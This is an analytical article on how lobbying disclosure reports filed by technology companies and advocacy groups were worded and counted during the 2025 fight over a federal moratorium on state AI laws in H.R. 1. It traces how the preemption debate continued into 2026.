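A search for reports that contain both "H.R. 1" and "artificial intelligence" would return the one in the last row of the table, although the filer listed them under different subjects. In that report on congress.wiki, the filer named H.R. 1 on its tax page, for business deductions of state and local taxes. It wrote "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" on a separate page about consumer issues, beside data privacy and cybersecurity. Its other pages concern insurance regulation, remote notarisation and financial rules.

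The same search would also return Meta's report. Requiring both terms on the same page would remove the insurance filer's report and keep Meta's, but it would miss Google's Jeffries report unless the search included "AI" as well as "artificial intelligence".

### Why Anthropic was more specific than Meta

Anthropic, Encode AI and Demand Progress, which opposed the moratorium, named the AI provisions of H.R. 1 in their reports. Meta and Google, which reportedly supported it, named only the bill. One explanation is that supporters wanted to hide their lobbying for the moratorium. A tech lobbyist had told Obsolete that the big companies were afraid of looking greedy, which is a possible motive.

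But habit is at least as good an explanation for Meta's wording. Meta listed eleven bills on its computer-industry page and didn't describe a provision of any of them. The title of the App Store Accountability Act is enough to show its subject, unlike that of H.R. 1, but Meta may simply have treated a huge budget bill like all the others on its list. Encode AI, by contrast, described the relevant provisions of every bill in its report, including those unrelated to the moratorium.

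An AI advocacy group had one obvious reason to lobby on H.R. 1, while a company the size of Google had several, and the bill's title alone covered them all. Marshall and Popp's report is another reason to doubt that filers deliberately concealed an interest in AI, because their client was apparently a technology company and they still wrote that its interest in the bill included AI.

The difference in wording would bias a count of AI lobbying. A researcher who counted only reports that tie H.R. 1 to AI would find Anthropic, Encode AI and Demand Progress but miss Meta and Google, and could conclude that the moratorium's opponents did most of the lobbying. Counting every technology company that named the bill would add Meta and Google, but also companies that cared only about their taxes.

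Neither total spending nor its change over time reliably shows how hard each side lobbied on the moratorium. Meta spent more than six times as much as Anthropic in the second quarter, but H.R. 1 appears on one of the ten pages in Meta's report, compared with two of the three in Anthropic's. Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter to $920,000 in the second, which would fit a campaign against the moratorium, but it rose again to $1 million in the third, according to Axios, after the Senate had removed the provision. Meta's spending fell from $8 million in the first quarter to less than $6 million in the second, when its lobbyists were reportedly urging the Senate to keep the moratorium.

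## How the filings have been counted and interpreted since July 2025

### What each count measured

Journalists and watchdog groups began adding up the second-quarter reports within days of the 21 July deadline. In *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, Minkin (2025) of Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, found that eight companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. Meta spent the most, $13.8 million. The others were Alphabet, ByteDance, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Snap and X. Minkin opens the article by linking the money to the moratorium, "a move heavily backed by Big Tech". But the $36 million covers lobbying on every subject. ByteDance, for example, was facing a law that required it to sell TikTok, and Minkin notes that Meta stood to gain from the tax provisions of H.R. 1.

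The *Financial Times* reported on 23 July that more than 500 organisations had lobbied Congress or the administration on AI between January and June, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). That was almost double the 2023 figure but about the same as in the first half of 2024, so the moratorium doesn't seem to have drawn many new organisations into AI lobbying. The count doesn't measure whether those already lobbying spent more or worked harder.

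The two analyses disagree about OpenAI, which spent $1.2 million in those six months according to Minkin and $1.8 million according to the *Financial Times*. The larger figure may include spending by OpenAI's nonprofit, which reports separately, or count fees to outside firms twice, since the in-house total already covers them.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (December 2025) put outside lobbying firms' AI-related income for the first three quarters of 2025 at almost $92 million. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (March 2026) put the full-year total at almost $130 million, with a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. The analysts selected reports that contained any of about 30 keywords, including "large language model" but also "robotics", "internet of things" and "smart glasses".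 They acknowledge that some of the money paid for work other than AI lobbying.

In an extreme case, Bloomberg Government attributes all of the 2025 income of Stewart Jeffries's firm to clients with AI interests, namely Google, Amazon, Meta and Uber. Google is therefore not the only possible client for the Jeffries report that named H.R. 1, although the wording still points to Google. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government that "there is no such thing as an AI client", because every client now uses AI. By May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026) described the total simply as a record $130 million of "AI lobbying".

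Bloomberg Government's total leaves out in-house reports, including Anthropic's and Encode AI's, which are among the few that explicitly connect H.R. 1 with AI.

### Public Citizen's count of AI lobbyists

Public Citizen, which had campaigned against the moratorium, published the most detailed count, *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), in February 2026. Tanglis and O'Grady searched the House's lobbying data from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and systems, and data centres. They also searched for variants such as "A.I." and a few related terms, such as "large language model" and "facial recognition". About 90 per cent of the lobbyists they found for 2025 mentioned AI itself.

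In 2025, 3,570 lobbyists reported working on these subjects at least once. That was 26 per cent of the 13,699 federal lobbyists in OpenSecrets' data, up from 11 per cent in 2022. The number of clients rose from just over 300 to more than 1,000 in the same three years. The client count is about twice the *Financial Times* figure, but it covers twelve months instead of six and includes data centres.

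Many lobbyists work for several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each lobbyist-client pair. They found 6,110 pairs in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. Companies and corporate trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 2025 pairs, or 82 per cent. The other 1,094 belonged to unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients. A pair counts the same whether the lobbyist worked on AI all year or raised it in one meeting.

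The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft (63), Meta (55), Intuit (51), and Amazon and Adobe (48 each). Google had 45 and Andreessen Horowitz 42. The top 31 also include the drug-industry association PhRMA, with 30, and the American Hospital Association and Walmart, with 28 each.

Tanglis and O'Grady warn that any search for specific phrases will undercount lobbying. For example, a filer who wrote "energy infrastructure" may have been lobbying on data centres, but the search omits that filer.

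For anyone studying the moratorium, overcounting is probably the larger error. The search terms don't include preemption or state law, so a hospital association concerned with AI in medicine counts the same as a trade group that wanted state AI laws blocked. Also requiring clients to have named H.R. 1 would not solve this, because the American Hospital Association lobbied on the bill too, presumably over Medicaid, and would still be counted.

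### What the totals imply about spending on the moratorium

Meta's report for the second quarter of 2025 shows how little a total reveals. Let *T* be Meta's total spending for the quarter, *h* the part it spent on H.R. 1, and *m* the part it spent on the moratorium. The filing establishes only that

0 ≤ *m* ≤ *h* ≤ *T*

where *T* is $5.96 million if Meta amended its report as it appears to have done. Meta named the bill, so *h* was presumably above zero, but one meeting would have been enough. At the other extreme, *h* could equal *T* only if Meta had spent nothing on all the other subjects in its ten-page report. The true maximum must be lower, but the filing doesn't show by how much.

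Adding companies together doesn't narrow the range. The minimums still add up to zero, and the maximums add up to the combined total, so the eight companies Issue One counted spent between nothing and $36 million on the moratorium. House Republicans didn't publish the moratorium until May, so excluding Meta's spending for January to March, which Axios put at $8 million, lowers the maximum to about $28 million.

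Spending after the Senate vote is another reason to doubt that the moratorium accounted for much of the companies' lobbying. In *As Big Tech Gears Up for the 2026 Midterms*, Minkin (2025) reported that seven of the companies (all but Nvidia) spent roughly $16 million from July to September, their highest combined third-quarter total in any year. They had averaged about $17 million a quarter in the first half of the year. If the moratorium had accounted for much of that, spending should have fallen further once it was gone, unless the companies moved straight on to the next attempt at preemption.

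Combined totals can also mix supporters with opponents. Bloomberg Government's total has this problem because it includes law firms such as Holland & Knight, which lobbies on AI for both the self-driving car company Waymo and the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group. The problem isn't serious for Issue One's 2025 list, which includes no company known to have opposed the moratorium. Public Citizen's 82 per cent is also not the share that wanted preemption, because it counts companies like Anthropic as corporate.

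Anthropic could have spent more on the moratorium than Meta did. If Anthropic devoted half of its $920,000 to it and Meta devoted a twentieth of its $5.96 million, Anthropic spent $460,000 and Meta spent $298,000. These shares are invented, but the filings are consistent with them.

Some watchdogs have used much broader totals. In *Robo-Trump*, Public Citizen's Claypool (2025) cited $314 million in technology-sector lobbying when discussing the Republican effort to override state AI laws. The figure covers two OpenSecrets industry categories over nine months, and the largest spenders include eBay and a video-game trade association. Tech Oversight's *653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* (2026) cited $20 million in first-quarter spending by 11 companies, alongside a claim that Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft were among those pushing for "blanket AI preemption".

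The watchdogs' best reply is that the vagueness of the filings is itself the problem. Only the companies know how much they spent on the moratorium, and they don't have to disclose it on the form. If critics had to prove an exact amount before objecting, companies would benefit from describing their lobbying as vaguely as possible. There is also evidence beyond the filings. Reporters had found lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pressing the Senate to adopt the moratorium, and trade associations backed it openly. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) called preemption "a dominant subject" of the previous year's AI lobbying.

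This reply is convincing about which side the companies were on. It also supports the case for requiring filers to name the provision they lobbied on, as the House's guidance already calls for. But press reports about lobbyists' requests are not enough to estimate how much of the $36 million in general lobbying was spent on the campaign for the moratorium.

### Reports after H.R. 1 became law

H.R. 1 stayed in the filings after President Trump signed it, but under several names. One second-quarter report on congress.wiki already lists it as "Public Law No: 119-21 (H.R. 1 - 119th Congress)". In congress.wiki's *2025 third_quarter Filing*, a filer with telecommunications interests used "P.L. 119-21" for provisions on spectrum auctions. Congress.wiki's *2025 fourth_quarter Filing*, which looks like the same filer's next report, lists "implementation" of the spectrum and corporate tax provisions.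 An insurance filer used "PL 119-21" in another *2025 third_quarter Filing* on congress.wiki. A *Lobbying Report* signed on 20 October, apparently filed by the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, still uses "H.R. 1" on at least eight issue pages, mostly about taxes.

The campaign for preemption continued after H.R. 1. Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reports that Republicans circulated new language in November 2025 to block enforcement of state AI laws. AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI* describes a threat to put such a provision in the annual defence authorisation bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework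 that called for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026).

Several reports from these months don't name preemption, though they might be expected to, as Encode AI's had in 2025. The Alliance for Secure AI Action, whose staff criticised the White House framework, listed the defence bill in its *Lobbying Report* for October to December. That could refer to preemption or to limits on chip exports, which lawmakers had considered for the same bill. The page also names two chip-security bills.

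A *Lobbying Report* for April to June 2026, almost certainly filed by Anthropic, lists the same lobbyist, Jared Powell, as Anthropic's 2025 report. Its closest reference to preemption is "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards". It also uses the phrase "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence" for about a dozen measures, including the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, where it is redundant. Anthropic had used the same phrase for H.R. 1 a year earlier, and it may have been standard wording there rather than a deliberate effort to specify the moratorium.

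Some later reports are even less informative. One *Lobbying Report* on AI research, signed in January 2026, lists bills that had expired with the previous Congress a year earlier, but a keyword count of AI lobbying would still include the report.

### Preemption and company spending in late 2026

Preemption remained unresolved in Congress in autumn 2026, but the newer proposals combined it with federal rules. In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.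 In 2025, Anthropic and Encode opposed a moratorium without a federal standard, which doesn't show how they would respond to such a bill.

Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company. That is close to what it spent when the moratorium was before Congress. AI developers' spending has grown much faster. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Preemption is only one possible reason for this growth. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) points to the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's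 models in June.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 per cent more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' figures in Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have counted outside firms' fees twice. Issue One and Axios also give different figures for Google's second-quarter spending, $5.3 million and $3.57 million respectively. A trend is therefore reliable only if all its figures come from the same source.

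Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, argues in the POGO article that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The article also notes that some AI companies favour more oversight, and Steinhauser's own group files lobbying reports. Far larger sums fall outside lobbying reports. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, none of which counts as lobbying on an LD-2 report.
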